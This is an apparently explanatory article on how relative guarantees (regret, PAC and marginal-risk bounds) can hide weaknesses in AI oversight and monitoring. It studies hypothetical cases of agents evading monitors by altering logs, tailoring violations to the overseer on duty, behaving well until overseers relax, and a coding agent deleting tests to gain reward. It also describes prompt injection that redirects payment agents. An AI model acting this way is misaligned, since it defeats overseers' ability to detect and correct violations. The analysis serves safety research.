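# Guarantees relative to a comparison class and what they hide in AI oversight

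## What it means for a guarantee to be relative to a comparison class

A relative guarantee is a proof that a system does nearly as well as the best member of a stated set, called the comparison class. The class may contain decision rules, statistical models, tests, human mentors or strategies for arguing a case. Much of machine learning theory consists of such guarantees, and AI safety researchers have used the same form in proposals for how people might oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. A relative guarantee doesn't establish how good the best member is, so if every member does badly, a system can satisfy the guarantee and do badly too.

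The same gap appears in the safety frameworks that set out how AI companies will handle severe risks from their models. Many companies assess *marginal risk*, meaning how much a model adds to the risk that some baseline already carries. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with such frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to a baseline of competitors' models. OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI judged the overall risk not to rise meaningfully and kept its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting that framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety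 rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still classified a new model under it. The April 2026 edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* argues that releasing a model probably adds little risk of misuse if similarly capable models are already available with few protections. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves room for the same argument, but promises that the company's risk reports will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

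None of these comparisons determines the total risk. Suppose, as Williams and colleagues do, that one poorly protected model carries a 1 percent chance of an event in which people lose control of an AI system. A second developer releases an equally risky model and correctly reports that it is no worse than what was already on the market. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event is now about 2 percent. After ten such releases it is 9.6 percent, and every developer after the first could truthfully have made the same report. The second developer's report would also have been the same if both models had carried a 20 percent chance.

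### The inequality and its two parts

Stating the mathematical version takes a few terms. Take a company that wants software to read an AI model's output and flag violations of some rule. A *policy* is any rule for turning what one has observed into an action, here "flag" or "pass"; it can be a program or a person's settled habits, and it can involve chance. When the only action is a prediction, learning theorists usually call the rule a *hypothesis*. The *loss* is a number that scores how badly a policy does. For the moment, let it be the share of violations that the policy misses. That share depends on which violations come up, so the theorist also needs a *distribution*, which assigns a probability to each case the policy might meet, and the loss of the policy is then its average over that distribution. (Some results do without a distribution and add up the loss over whatever sequence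 of cases actually arrives.)

Write L(s) for the loss of the system s, and C for the comparison class. Each member c of the class is a *comparator*. Nearly every guarantee in the following sections is a variant of one inequality:

L(s) ≤ min L(c) + ε

The minimum is over all comparators c in C, and ε is an allowance that typically shrinks as the system gets more data. In many theorems, the inequality holds only with high probability, say 95 percent, because any learner can go wrong on an unlucky sample.

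The loss of the system splits into two parts:

L(s) = min L(c) + [L(s) − min L(c)]

The first term is the *best-in-class loss*, and the bracket is the *excess*. The theorem bounds the excess by ε but does not bound the best-in-class loss, which depends on the class and the world and would be the same if nobody had built the system. For a learner that acts over many rounds, the accumulated excess is called *regret*, and a regret bound is an upper limit on it.

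Suppose three human reviewers check the model's output. None of them raises false alarms, but they miss 40, 35 and 30 percent of violations. A developer proves that a new automated system is within one percentage point of the best of the three. The system may then miss up to 31 percent, or 310 out of 1,000 violations. Of these, 300 belong to the best-in-class loss and at most 10 to the excess. If the developer works for another year and tightens ε from one point to a tenth of a point, the guarantee becomes ten times tighter, but the ceiling drops only from 310 to 301 and the company is hardly any safer.

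Changing the class does far more. With ε held at one point:

| Shares of violations that the reviewers in the class miss | Best-in-class loss | What the system may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 41% |
| 40%, 35%, 30% | 30% | 31% |
| 40%, 35%, 30%, 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 40%, 35%, 30%, 0% | 0% | 1% |

In all four rows the developer can advertise a system "within one point of the best reviewer". (Holding ε fixed flatters the larger classes a little. A learner generally needs more data to match the best of many comparators than the best of a few, so a richer class tends to lower the first term and raise the second.)

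The class also leaves out combinations of the three reviewers, so the guarantee does not compare the system with them. One such combination is the policy "flag whenever any of the three reviewers flags". If the reviewers' misses are independent, this policy misses only 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.30 of the violations, or 4.2 percent. More plausibly, the reviewers all miss the same hard cases and the policy misses more than that, though never more than the best reviewer's 30 percent. A system that misses 31 percent still meets the guarantee, even where the combined policy would have missed a small fraction of that.

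The inequality runs in one direction only, so the system may outperform all three reviewers, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will.

### Getting from a relative guarantee to an absolute one

If we know that the best comparator's loss is at most some number B, we can conclude that L(s) ≤ B + ε. This is an absolute guarantee, but it depends on finding B, which is the only hard part.

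One way is to assume that the truth lies in the class, so that some comparator makes no mistakes. This is the *realizable* setting. The best-in-class loss is then zero, and the inequality reduces to L(s) ≤ ε, the last row of the table. In the *agnostic* setting, the theorist makes no such assumption, and the most anyone can promise is to match the best-in-class loss, whatever it is. A realizable theorem therefore looks like an absolute guarantee, and it is one wherever its assumption is true. The assumption is false for the original three reviewers, since each of them misses something.

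Anthropic's policy contains a non-mathematical analogue of the realizable case. In one scenario, Anthropic makes a purely relative promise to meet or exceed the overall risk reduction of its competitors. But the scenario applies only if there is strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. This condition adds an absolute standard that the competitors must meet. Without it, the promise would commit Anthropic only to being as careful as its competitors, however careful they were.

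The other way is to measure, for example by planting 200 known violations in the company's stream and counting how many the best reviewer catches. This kind of check is common, and where it is possible it closes much of the gap. It is harder to rely on when overseeing advanced AI, because someone has to be able to write a violation and recognise it afterwards. The cases that worry researchers most are those in which no available person can tell a good answer from a subtly bad one. Planted violations measure reviewers only on the kinds of violation people already know how to produce.

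### Why theorists settle for relative guarantees

Without assumptions about the environment, there is usually no theorem that bounds L(s) directly, and a counting argument shows why.

Suppose a company has 1,000 transcripts, each of which either contains a violation or doesn't. An auditor reveals the correct labels of 100, and a system has to guess the other 900, with misses and false alarms both counted as errors. If nothing ties the hidden labels to the revealed ones, the hidden labels can fall in 2^900 ways. Whatever rule the system uses, its guess on each hidden transcript is wrong in exactly half of those labellings. The rule therefore makes 450 errors on average across all labellings, so there is at least one labelling on which it makes 450 or more. A theorem that promised an error rate below 10 percent for every possible labelling would be false.

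A relative guarantee still holds in the same setting. Suppose the auditor picked the 100 transcripts at random. Each reviewer's error rate on those 100 is then a reasonable estimate of their error rate on the rest, no matter what the labels are or what produced them. A system that copies the reviewer with the best record on the sample will probably have an error rate close to that of the best of the three, and closer still with a larger sample. If the labels are coin flips, the system will be wrong about half the time, but so will the reviewers. Unpredictable labels raise both the system's error rate and the best reviewer's, and the guarantee limits only the difference between them.

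So the theorist avoids an assumption about the world, but the user of the theorem must instead choose a class that contains something good. This is often reasonable, because a user may know a lot about the reviewers and very little about where the labels come from.

Companies give similar reasons for comparing themselves with each other. Williams and colleagues note that a model's absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little evidence for calibration, but that a comparison can still be meaningful. Anthropic cites a lack of control. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in its 2026 rewrite, arguing that the overall level of risk depends on several developers and that if a careful company paused alone,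 the least careful might set the pace. The first claim is correct whether or not one accepts the second, and the counting argument runs into the same obstacle, because nobody can promise an outcome that depends mostly on things outside their control.

The usefulness of a relative guarantee also depends on the decision at hand. If the company has to use either one of the three reviewers or the new system, knowing that the system is within a point of the best reviewer is nearly all it needs. If the company could instead choose not to release the AI model, it needs to know whether 31 percent is tolerable, and the guarantee has no bearing on that.

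### Four questions to put to any such guarantee

Two theorems can prove the inequality above, yet one can be far more useful than the other. Most of this difference depends on the answers to four questions, and marginal risk illustrates how each can matter.

A relative guarantee depends on who is in the comparison class. When the baseline is a competitor's model, the least responsible developer sets the standard, and a single defection can loosen it for everyone. Williams and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom. Learning theorists use a stricter baseline, the best member of the class, whereas the company clauses allow comparison with a lax one. Of the three reviewers, the best misses 31 percent and a laxer one misses 41 percent.

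A comparator's loss is often a hypothetical figure for how things would have gone if the comparator had been in charge. For example, a company that lowers its safeguards against biological misuse relies on the hypothetical that a terrorist would otherwise have got the same help from a rival's model. For that to be right, the terrorist must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

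The meaning of an average also depends on what it is taken over. A system that misses 310 of 1,000 violations has a loss of 31 percent whether the misses are all trivial or include all 50 of the violations that could get someone killed. For accidents such as harmful medical advice, harm can be measured per user or in total. If a second model gives bad advice at the same rate per user as the first and doubles the total number of users, harm per user stays the same but the number of people harmed doubles.

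Comparison classes differ in the computation and knowledge they assume. Some theorists admit comparators that no existing computer could run, or that have information nobody has. Others restrict the class to what a small program can do quickly, which makes matching the best comparator easier but less valuable. The choice matters a good deal in debate, where two AI systems argue before a judge, because a proof may rest on debaters with unlimited computing power. For companies the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, since they seldom know in detail what a rival's model can do or what protections surround it, and they struggle to assess even their own. Williams and colleagues cite Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter tier of safeguards, before the company had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

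## Regret bounds when the environment reacts to the learner

In online learning, a branch of learning theory, a learner makes decisions in rounds, with no assumptions about where the cases come from. Its guarantees are regret bounds, and the simplest one concerns a learner that takes advice from several experts. Suppose a company has 100 candidate overseers for an AI agent, some people and some programs. In each round the agent submits a piece of work, every overseer gives a verdict, and the learner, itself a program, adopts one of the verdicts. An audit then reveals the right answer. The learner's loss is 1 if the adopted verdict was wrong and 0 if it was right. Bubeck's *Introduction to regret analysis* measures regret in such a game against the best fixed action, which here means a rule such as "always adopt overseer 17's verdict".

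### Exponential weights

The standard algorithm for this game keeps a weight for each overseer and works as follows.

1. Give each of the N overseers a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an overseer at random, with probability proportional to weight, and adopt that overseer's verdict.
3. After the audit, multiply every overseer's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the overseer's loss in that round and η is a small positive number, the learning rate.

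With η = 0.061, each wrong verdict cuts an overseer's weight by about 6 percent, so an overseer with 50 more mistakes than a colleague has about a twentieth of the colleague's weight.

The proof tracks the sum of the weights. If the learner does badly, most of the weight must have been on overseers who were wrong, so the sum has been falling fast. But the sum can't fall below the weight of the best overseer, so the learner can't do much worse than that overseer.

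Write L for the learner's expected loss over T rounds and L\* for the loss of the best overseer. The total starts at N and ends no lower than e^(−ηL\*). In a round where the learner's expected loss is q, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that the total shrinks at least to e^(−ηq + η²/8) times its previous value. Multiplying over all the rounds gives

e^(−ηL\*) ≤ N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

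and taking logarithms gives

L ≤ L\* + (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A small η makes the learner slow to drop bad overseers, and a large one makes it overreact to single mistakes. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which limits the regret to at most √((T/2) ln N).

For 100 overseers and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is √(5,000 × 4.605), or about 152 mistakes more than the best overseer makes. That is about 0.015 per round, regardless of how accurate the best overseer is. The learner's expected total is therefore at most about 252 mistakes if the best overseer is wrong in 1 percent of rounds, and at most about 4,152 if it is wrong in 40 percent.

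Enlarging the class raises the bound only slowly, because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm. With 10,000 candidates instead of 100, it rises from 152 to 215. Even for a class of 2^1000 programs, it is about 1,862, or 0.19 per round, although no computer could store that many weights.

### Scoring the comparator on the learner's own history

The derivation does not depend on how the losses arise, so the bound holds even if the AI agent tracks which overseers the learner has been trusting and changes its work accordingly. But L\* then counts mistakes on cases that the learner's own choices helped produce. Bubeck describes the comparator's loss as the smallest loss the player could have had by knowing all of the adversary's choices, where "adversary" means whatever sets the losses, malicious or not. This description is correct only if the adversary would have made the same choices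 against a different player.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning once this assumption fails. An *oblivious* adversary sets losses that depend only on the current action. An *adaptive* adversary can make the loss in round t depend on everything the learner has done so far, so we write that loss as f_t(x_1, …, x_t). Suppose the learner plays X_1, …, X_T. Its ordinary regret, which theorists also call *external regret*, is the largest value, over all constant actions y, of

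E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y)]

where E is the average over the learner's random choices. In the second term, y replaces the learner's action in one round at a time, while the adversary goes on reacting to the learner's real history. Arora and colleagues compare this to a player who somehow plays y in secret. They propose *policy regret* instead, the largest value of

E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − Σ f_t(y, …, y)

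Here the comparator plays y from the first round and the adversary reacts to that. If the adversary is oblivious, the two quantities are equal.

External regret and policy regret can differ greatly. Suppose that overseer A, alone among the 100, approves changes to the agent's own logs, and that after any such change the agent can get a violation past all 100 overseers in the next round. A learner that always follows A is wrong in nearly all of the 10,000 rounds. External regret scores every comparator on the same altered logs, so each of them is also wrong in nearly all rounds, and the learner's regret is at most 1, well within the bound of 152. The losses don't move the learner away from A, because they shrink all the weights by the same factor. Suppose also that overseer B never approves a change to the logs and is wrong in 5 percent of cases when the logs are unaltered. A company that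 had followed B from the start would have seen about 500 mistakes, so the policy regret is about 9,500.

Arora and colleagues write that an algorithm that works this way merely learns "how to make its competitors look bad". Exponential weights doesn't choose actions for this effect, but its regret bound doesn't rule it out.

### Why no learner can guarantee low policy regret

Policy regret is the more useful measure, but Arora and colleagues prove in their first theorem that no learner can keep it sublinear in T against every adaptive adversary. Sublinear regret means that the average regret per round tends to zero as T grows.

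The proof uses an adversary that reacts only to the learner's first action. The learner has observed nothing before round one, so its first action follows a fixed distribution. Let y be an action it plays first with probability p > 0. The adversary assigns every action a loss of 0 in round one. In every later round, it assigns every action a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was y, and 0 otherwise, so the learner's later choices don't affect its loss.

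The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1). Its external regret is zero because all actions incur the same loss in any given round. A player who had stuck to any action other than y would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is at least p(T − 1), which grows linearly with T.

With p = 1/2 and 10,000 rounds, the expected loss is about 5,000, which is the average of two equally likely outcomes. The learner loses either nothing or 9,999, and its external regret is zero in both cases.

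If the learner spreads its first choice evenly over 100 actions, p is 0.01 and the expected loss against this adversary is only about 100. But a harsher adversary can punish every first action except the one the learner is least likely to take. The probability of punishment is then at least 0.99, and the expected loss is at least 9,899.

The theorem establishes that any useful bound on policy regret needs an assumption about how the environment reacts. An environment in which the first move determines everything that follows is contrived, and the theorem is no evidence that such environments are common. The closest real counterpart to such an environment is a mistake that nobody can undo.

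The same paper describes a second, less artificial adversary, which targets EXP3, a version of exponential weights for learners that see only the loss of the action they took. The adversary runs its own copy of EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. EXP3 drifts towards choosing uniformly, which with two actions means losing about 1/2 every round. A player who stuck to either action would do far better, because the copy would keep lowering that action's probability, and therefore its loss. An AI agent would have a similar effect if it could predict which overseer was likely to be on duty and tailored its violations to that overseer's weaknesses.

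### Environments that forget

The fix is to assume that the environment reacts only to the learner's recent actions. An adversary has memory m if its loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. An oblivious adversary has memory 0. A fixed penalty for switching actions requires memory 1.

Arora and colleagues show how to convert any algorithm with sublinear external regret into one with sublinear policy regret against such an adversary. Their method, *mini-batching*, divides the T rounds into batches of length τ. At the start of each batch, the original algorithm selects an action, and the learner plays it for the whole batch. At the end, the algorithm receives the batch's average loss as though it were the loss of a single round.

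This works because the environment forgets during the batch. In the first m rounds, earlier actions can still affect the losses, and they can distort the comparison by at most m. After that, the environment reacts just as it would have done if the learner had always played the current action, so the hypothetical history and the real one agree. If the original algorithm has regret at most R(J) over J rounds, and τ is greater than m, the policy regret is at most

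τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the original regret with each batch treated as one long round, the second adds up the distortion at the start of each batch, and the third covers an incomplete batch at the end. Longer batches raise the first and third terms and lower the second. If R(J) is √J, batches of length T^(1/3) balance the first two terms, and the bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. At T = 10,000, ignoring constants, the bound rises from about 100 to about 464.

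The constants conceal quite a lot, and the most important is m. These are the full bounds for R(J) = √J and T = 10,000:

| Memory m | Policy regret with batches of 22 | Best batch length | Policy regret at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 946 | 32 | 910 |
| 10 | 5,036 | 138 | 2,037 |
| 100 | no guarantee | 568 | 4,712 |

The learner can run the method without knowing m, but then it can't choose the best batch length. With memory 100, for example, a batch of 22 is too short for the theorem to apply. Real algorithms also have regret bounds with larger constants than √J. EXP3's external regret is at most √(7Jk ln k) for k actions, or about 5,678 for 100 actions and 10,000 rounds. After conversion, the bound exceeds 10,000, the largest possible loss, even with memory 1.

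### An overseer who learns from what the system did

So far the learner has been choosing among overseers. Now suppose the learner is the AI system itself, the environment is a human reviewer, and the loss is the reviewer's disapproval. The reviewer also learns, trusting the system more after a run of good work and less after a bad surprise.

Bounded memory would mean that the reviewer's reaction to today's work depends only on the system's last m actions. Suppose the reviewer handles 50 cases a day and remembers nothing for longer than 30 working days, so m is 1,500. Each batch must then be longer than 1,500 cases. Over 10,000 cases, even the best batch length gives a regret bound above 10,000. Over a million cases, which would take this reviewer more than 50 years, the bound is still about 0.24 per case.

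People remember a betrayal for longer than 30 days. A written policy that the company tightens after every incident has no fixed memory limit, and neither does an automated monitor that engineers retrain on the full archive of logs. A company could impose a limit by rotating its reviewers or by resetting the monitor to an old version every month, but that would discard the experience that makes an overseer hard to fool. Mini-batching also requires the system to repeat each policy for longer than the overseer's memory, even if the policy turns out to be harmful.

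Some of the cost is unavoidable. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, point to a 2014 lower bound by Dekel and co-authors, which implies that no algorithm with feedback only on its own actions can improve on the T^(2/3) rate in general. They also prove that low external regret and low policy regret can be incompatible. In their example the player earns rewards instead of suffering losses:

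- if the last two actions were the same, repeating that action earns 1/2 and switching earns 1;
- if the last two actions differed, every action earns 0.

Always playing the same action for 10,000 rounds earns about 5,000. No constant action earns more, so the policy regret is zero. But external regret holds the history fixed, and on that history the other action would have earned 1 in every round, or about 10,000 in total, so the external regret is about 5,000. Alternating between the two actions earns almost nothing but has almost no external regret, because every action would have earned nothing on that history. Training the player for low external regret would therefore teach it to play badly.

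The same paper finds a more favourable case, in which both players pursue their own rewards with *stable* algorithms, such as exponential weights and EXP3. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last m actions alters its next choice only slightly on average. In this case, low external regret implies low policy regret, at least when the comparison counts only reactions to the last m actions. The theorem would cover two learners that adjust gradually to each other, but not an AI agent that behaves well until its overseers relax and then changes abruptly.

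*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends policy regret to a setting closer to oversight. The game has T episodes of several steps each. Both players observe only signals about the true state of the world, and the opponent responds to the learner's last m policies. The learner fits a model of both the world and the opponent, and plays the policy that looks best under the most favourable model still consistent with the data. It keeps each policy for a stretch that may double in length each time, but ends the stretch early if the data contradict the model. Its policy regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and Arora proves a matching lower bound. In the upper bound, the opponent's memory adds only a term proportional to m ln T.

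The better rate is possible because the opponent follows one response rule throughout, which the learner can gradually estimate. In the 2012 setting, losses could change arbitrarily from round to round. Arora's conditions are demanding when the opponent is an overseer:

- The rule itself has to stay fixed. An overseer may respond to new behaviour, but may not get better at responding.
- The response has to vary smoothly with the learner's policy. A company that imposed extra checks as soon as the system's violation rate passed 1 percent would break this condition.
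- The signals have to reveal enough about the hidden state within a limited number of steps.

Arora also covers memory that fades geometrically instead of stopping at m, which is more realistic for people.

### Regret bounds for iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems that are more capable than their human overseers. Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) describes a repeating cycle of two steps. In the amplification step, many copies of a trusted assistant work together, or one copy runs for much longer, to form a more capable team. In the distillation step, developers train a new assistant under the team's supervision, using imitation, rewards and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The new assistant should be stronger than the old one but weaker than the team, so that the team can still audit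 it. Zhu lists worst-case guarantees among the main open problems.

In the comments beneath the FAQ, which appeared on 1 July 2018, Christiano proposed using regret bounds for part of this problem, hoping to turn an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one. The team searches for inputs on which the new assistant would behave malignly, and repeats the search as training changes the assistant. Suppose the search breaks down into subtasks that are "not too hard", meaning that some learnable model performs them well on average. Copies of an assistant with low regret against that model will then perform them well too, and the team will usually find a bad input if there is one. If the search fails 10 percent of the time, 10 percent of the tests are wasted, but that doesn't mean the new assistant fails on 10 percent of inputs.

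A commenter objected that such a bound is only relative to the comparison class, and Christiano agreed that someone would have to argue separately that the class contains a good hypothesis. Part of that argument would come from testing models on tasks whose difficulty doesn't grow as models improve. The rest would come from assuming the AI can do something impactful in the world and arguing that the checks aren't much harder than that.

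The commenter then pointed out that if a model's regret so far is 1,000 below the proven limit, it could get the next 1,000 answers wrong without violating the bound. The same problem arises in the overseer example. If the learner's regret is only 10 after 9,800 rounds, the bound of 152 still allows 142 extra mistakes in the last 200 rounds, so the company can't assume from a good record that the final week will be good.

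Christiano accepted the arithmetic but replied that the bound still guarantees a minimum average performance on any sequence of queries. If the search can fail 1,000 times in a row, the team can run it 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training. If some comparator finds a bad input in 90 percent of 10,000 searches, for example, a learner with regret of at most 152 finds one in at least 8,848 of them, or about 88.5 percent. This is enough for a task that the team can easily repeat and that needs only one success.

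The commenter argued that where training depends on human feedback, the missing regret might be incurred after deployment, when people are far too slow to correct a fast AI system. The developer would then have to accept a slower system or carry on without enough feedback. Christiano conceded that this could happen, adding that the same is true of any machine learning system. He hoped to reduce the human's part to very small queries or remove it altogether, and put the chance of that above 50 percent, assuming that iterated amplification works at all.

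The commenter's argument shows that a bound on total regret does not protect any particular stretch of rounds, and Christiano doesn't dispute this in his replies. His own argument shows that repeated searches will succeed about as often as the best comparator's would, which is a narrower guarantee than safety after release. In the same thread, he also said that a system could perform arbitrarily badly after deployment until its developers added corrective data, which would generally be impossible for catastrophic failures.

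The distinction between external and policy regret reveals a further difficulty, though neither of them described it in those terms. While training continues, each search affects what the assistant becomes. An external regret bound compares the team's searches with the best alternative on the assistants that those searches helped produce. If early failures lead to an assistant that nobody can check, every alternative looks bad as well. The commenter raised a similar concern by asking what would happen if training produced an assistant that no learnable model could verify. Christiano answered that the training method has to be designed so that the overseer's job never becomes too hard. That requirement is reasonable, but a regret bound can't guarantee that the training method meets it.

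Christiano also suggests that once an assistant seems acceptable, developers can freeze it and continue testing for much longer. This removes part of the difficulty, because a frozen assistant that keeps no memory between tests is an oblivious environment. External and policy regret then coincide, so the floor on average performance can be taken at face value.

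## PAC bounds for learned reward models and monitors

If nothing in the environment reacts to the learner, theorists can use an older and simpler guarantee than a regret bound, called a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. The learner uses a batch of labelled examples to choose one hypothesis, then applies it to new cases from the same source. "Probably" allows for an unlucky batch, and "approximately" allows for some remaining error. Developers build two parts of AI oversight this way: *monitors*, which flag an AI system's bad actions, and *reward models*, which predict how highly people would rate an output.

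### The realizable and agnostic definitions

Let D be the distribution that produces the examples, H the class of hypotheses, and err(h) the probability that hypothesis h mislabels a new case from D. The learner receives m independent examples and outputs one hypothesis, ĥ. The class is PAC learnable if, for any error allowance ε and failure probability δ, some finite m is large enough to guarantee the following with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever D is:

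- in the realizable form, err(ĥ) ≤ ε, provided that some hypothesis in H makes no errors;
- in the agnostic form, err(ĥ) ≤ min err(h) + ε, where the minimum is over H.

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced the realizable form. The agnostic form is due to Haussler and to Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, according to *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021). Valiant also required the learner to finish in a reasonable time, and pointed out that secure ciphers, if they exist, are easy to compute but impossible to learn within that limit. The bounds below cover only the number of examples needed, not computing time.

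Both forms hold for every D, so the user doesn't need to know how often each kind of case comes up. But the new cases have to come from the same D as the examples.

### How many labelled examples a learner needs

The simplest learner tries every hypothesis on the sample and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. To bound its error, we start with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. For a single hypothesis h,

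P(|sample error of h − err(h)| > ε/2) ≤ 2e^(−mε²/2)

where the sample error is the share of the m examples that h gets wrong. This isn't enough on its own, because the learner picks its hypothesis after seeing the sample and may pick one that was merely lucky. The *union bound* covers this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So the chance that the sample misjudges any of the |H| hypotheses by more than ε/2 is at most 2|H|e^(−mε²/2), which is no more than δ if

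m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ)

If every hypothesis in H has a sample error within ε/2 of its true error, then the true error of the chosen hypothesis ĥ is at most ε/2 above its sample error. That sample error is no higher than the sample error of the best hypothesis in H, which is at most ε/2 above the best hypothesis's true error. Adding the two gaps gives err(ĥ) ≤ min err(h) + ε.

For a million hypotheses, a failure probability of 1 percent and an excess error of 0.02, the learner needs about 95,600 labelled examples. A billion hypotheses would need about 130,100, and halving the excess error would quadruple the number of examples needed.

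Under the realizable assumption, learning takes about a hundredth as many examples. A hypothesis with error above ε labels all m examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) combine this with the union bound to get m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ), or 922 examples for the same million hypotheses.

Modern neural networks are too large for this argument. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the agnostic formula requires about 55 trillion examples. In practice, developers test the finished network on examples they kept out of training. The class then has one member, and about 26,500 examples are enough to estimate its error to within one percentage point, again with 99 percent confidence. The two failures below affect this test as much as they affect the learning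 bound.

### The monitor that never raises an alarm

Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is a violation. A monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong only on the violations, so its error is 0.0001. Even if H also contains a perfect monitor, the silent monitor's error is within 0.02 of the perfect one's, so it satisfies the guarantee. If the agent takes a million actions a day, the silent monitor misses all of the roughly 100 violations among them.

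A learner that minimises errors may even choose the silent monitor over one that catches every violation. If the second monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions, its error is about 0.01, a hundred times that of the silent monitor, so rejecting it is correct by the learner's objective.

ε must be below 0.0001 to rule out the silent monitor when a perfect one is available. At ε = 0.00005, the realizable bound requires about 368,000 examples and the agnostic bound about 15 billion, although inequalities sharper than Hoeffding's reduce the agnostic figure when the best hypothesis is nearly perfect.

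Valiant's own illustration has the same gap. An urn contains marbles of at most 50 types, in unknown proportions. By Valiant's formula, someone who draws about 10,900 marbles can be 99 percent sure that the types drawn make up at least 99 percent of the urn, but rare enough types can still be missing from the draw.

Weighting missed violations more heavily than false alarms can make the learner select the useful monitor, but it greatly increases the number of examples needed. If a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the silent monitor's average loss is 0.1 and the over-eager monitor's is 0.01, so the learner selects the over-eager one, which is the useful one. But the loss now ranges from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 1, and the sample size in Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of that range. Keeping the excess loss at 0.02 would take about 96 billion examples. Weighting also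 adds no information about violations, and a sample of 95,600 actions contains only about ten of them. Measuring the miss rate on planted violations alone takes far fewer examples, but it has the limits described in the first section.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilution problem in agents that send emails and make payments. An attacker hides instructions in a document to change one field of the agent's command, such as the account to pay. Recipient and account fields made up about 12 percent of all fields, so a 1 percent limit on violations across all fields can allow violations in about 8 percent of recipient and account fields. The researchers tried several weighted losses, each with one alarm threshold shared by all kinds of field. Depending on the weighting and the model, violations in recipient and account fields rose as high as 21.2 percent,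 or the agent's measured usefulness fell as low as 0.4 percent. Separate thresholds for each kind of field kept these violations between 0 and 0.3 percent, with usefulness between 9.4 and 14.9 percent. The detector in this comparison could see the attacker's text, so a deployed one would probably do worse.

### Error-regret mismatch

Reward models have a different problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a language model's outputs, and developers fit a reward model to those judgements. They then train the language model to produce outputs with a high predicted reward. The reward model's PAC bound covers the outputs that people judged, but this training shifts the language model towards high-scoring outputs, including ones that the reward model overrates.

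*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls the resulting failure an *error-regret mismatch*: the reward model has low error on the data distribution, yet the policy trained on it has large regret. Regret here is the true reward that the policy loses compared with the best possible policy. The paper proves two results that look contradictory:

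- a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret, even in the worst case;
- for any fixed test error, some realistic data distributions allow a mismatch.

The two results are compatible because how low the error must be depends on the distribution. For any distribution that covers every action, some error level is low enough, but no single level is low enough for every distribution.

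A problem with a single decision shows why. Let R(a) be the true reward of action a, R̂(a) the predicted reward, and D(a) the action's share of the data. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the test error is the average of |R̂(a) − R(a)| over D. The trained policy picks the action â with the highest predicted reward, while the best action is a\*. Since R̂(â) is at least R̂(a\*), the regret R(a\*) − R(â) is at most the sum of the prediction errors on those two actions. If every action has a share of at least d, that sum is at most the test error divided by d, so a low enough test error limits the regret. But if some action's share is smaller than the permitted test error, the reward model can be completely wrong about that action and still pass.

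Suppose a coding agent can respond to a failing test in three ways:

| Response | Share of the labelled data | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 59.9% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Report that it can't find the bug | 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Delete the test | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model's average error is 0.001, and any large sample of data from the same source would confirm that. Before training, the agent earns a true reward of about 0.70 on average. After training, it deletes every test and earns no true reward, so its regret is 0.9.

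To guarantee a regret below 0.1 here, the developer would need a test error below 0.0001. Free text would require a much smaller error. Even if each word of a 100-word answer had a probability of one half, that answer would make up only about 10^−30 of the data, and the permitted error would be smaller still. This is a worst-case figure. Real reward models make similar mistakes on similar answers, so a sample can reveal an error without containing the exact answer that training will find. But nobody has a general bound on how much this helps.

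### What regularisation changes

Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the model they started with. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that similar mismatches persist under this kind of penalty. We can see why in the coding example by using an idealised formula from *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026). Each response's share after training is proportional to its original share times e^(β × predicted reward), where a larger β means a weaker penalty.

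| β | Tests deleted | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
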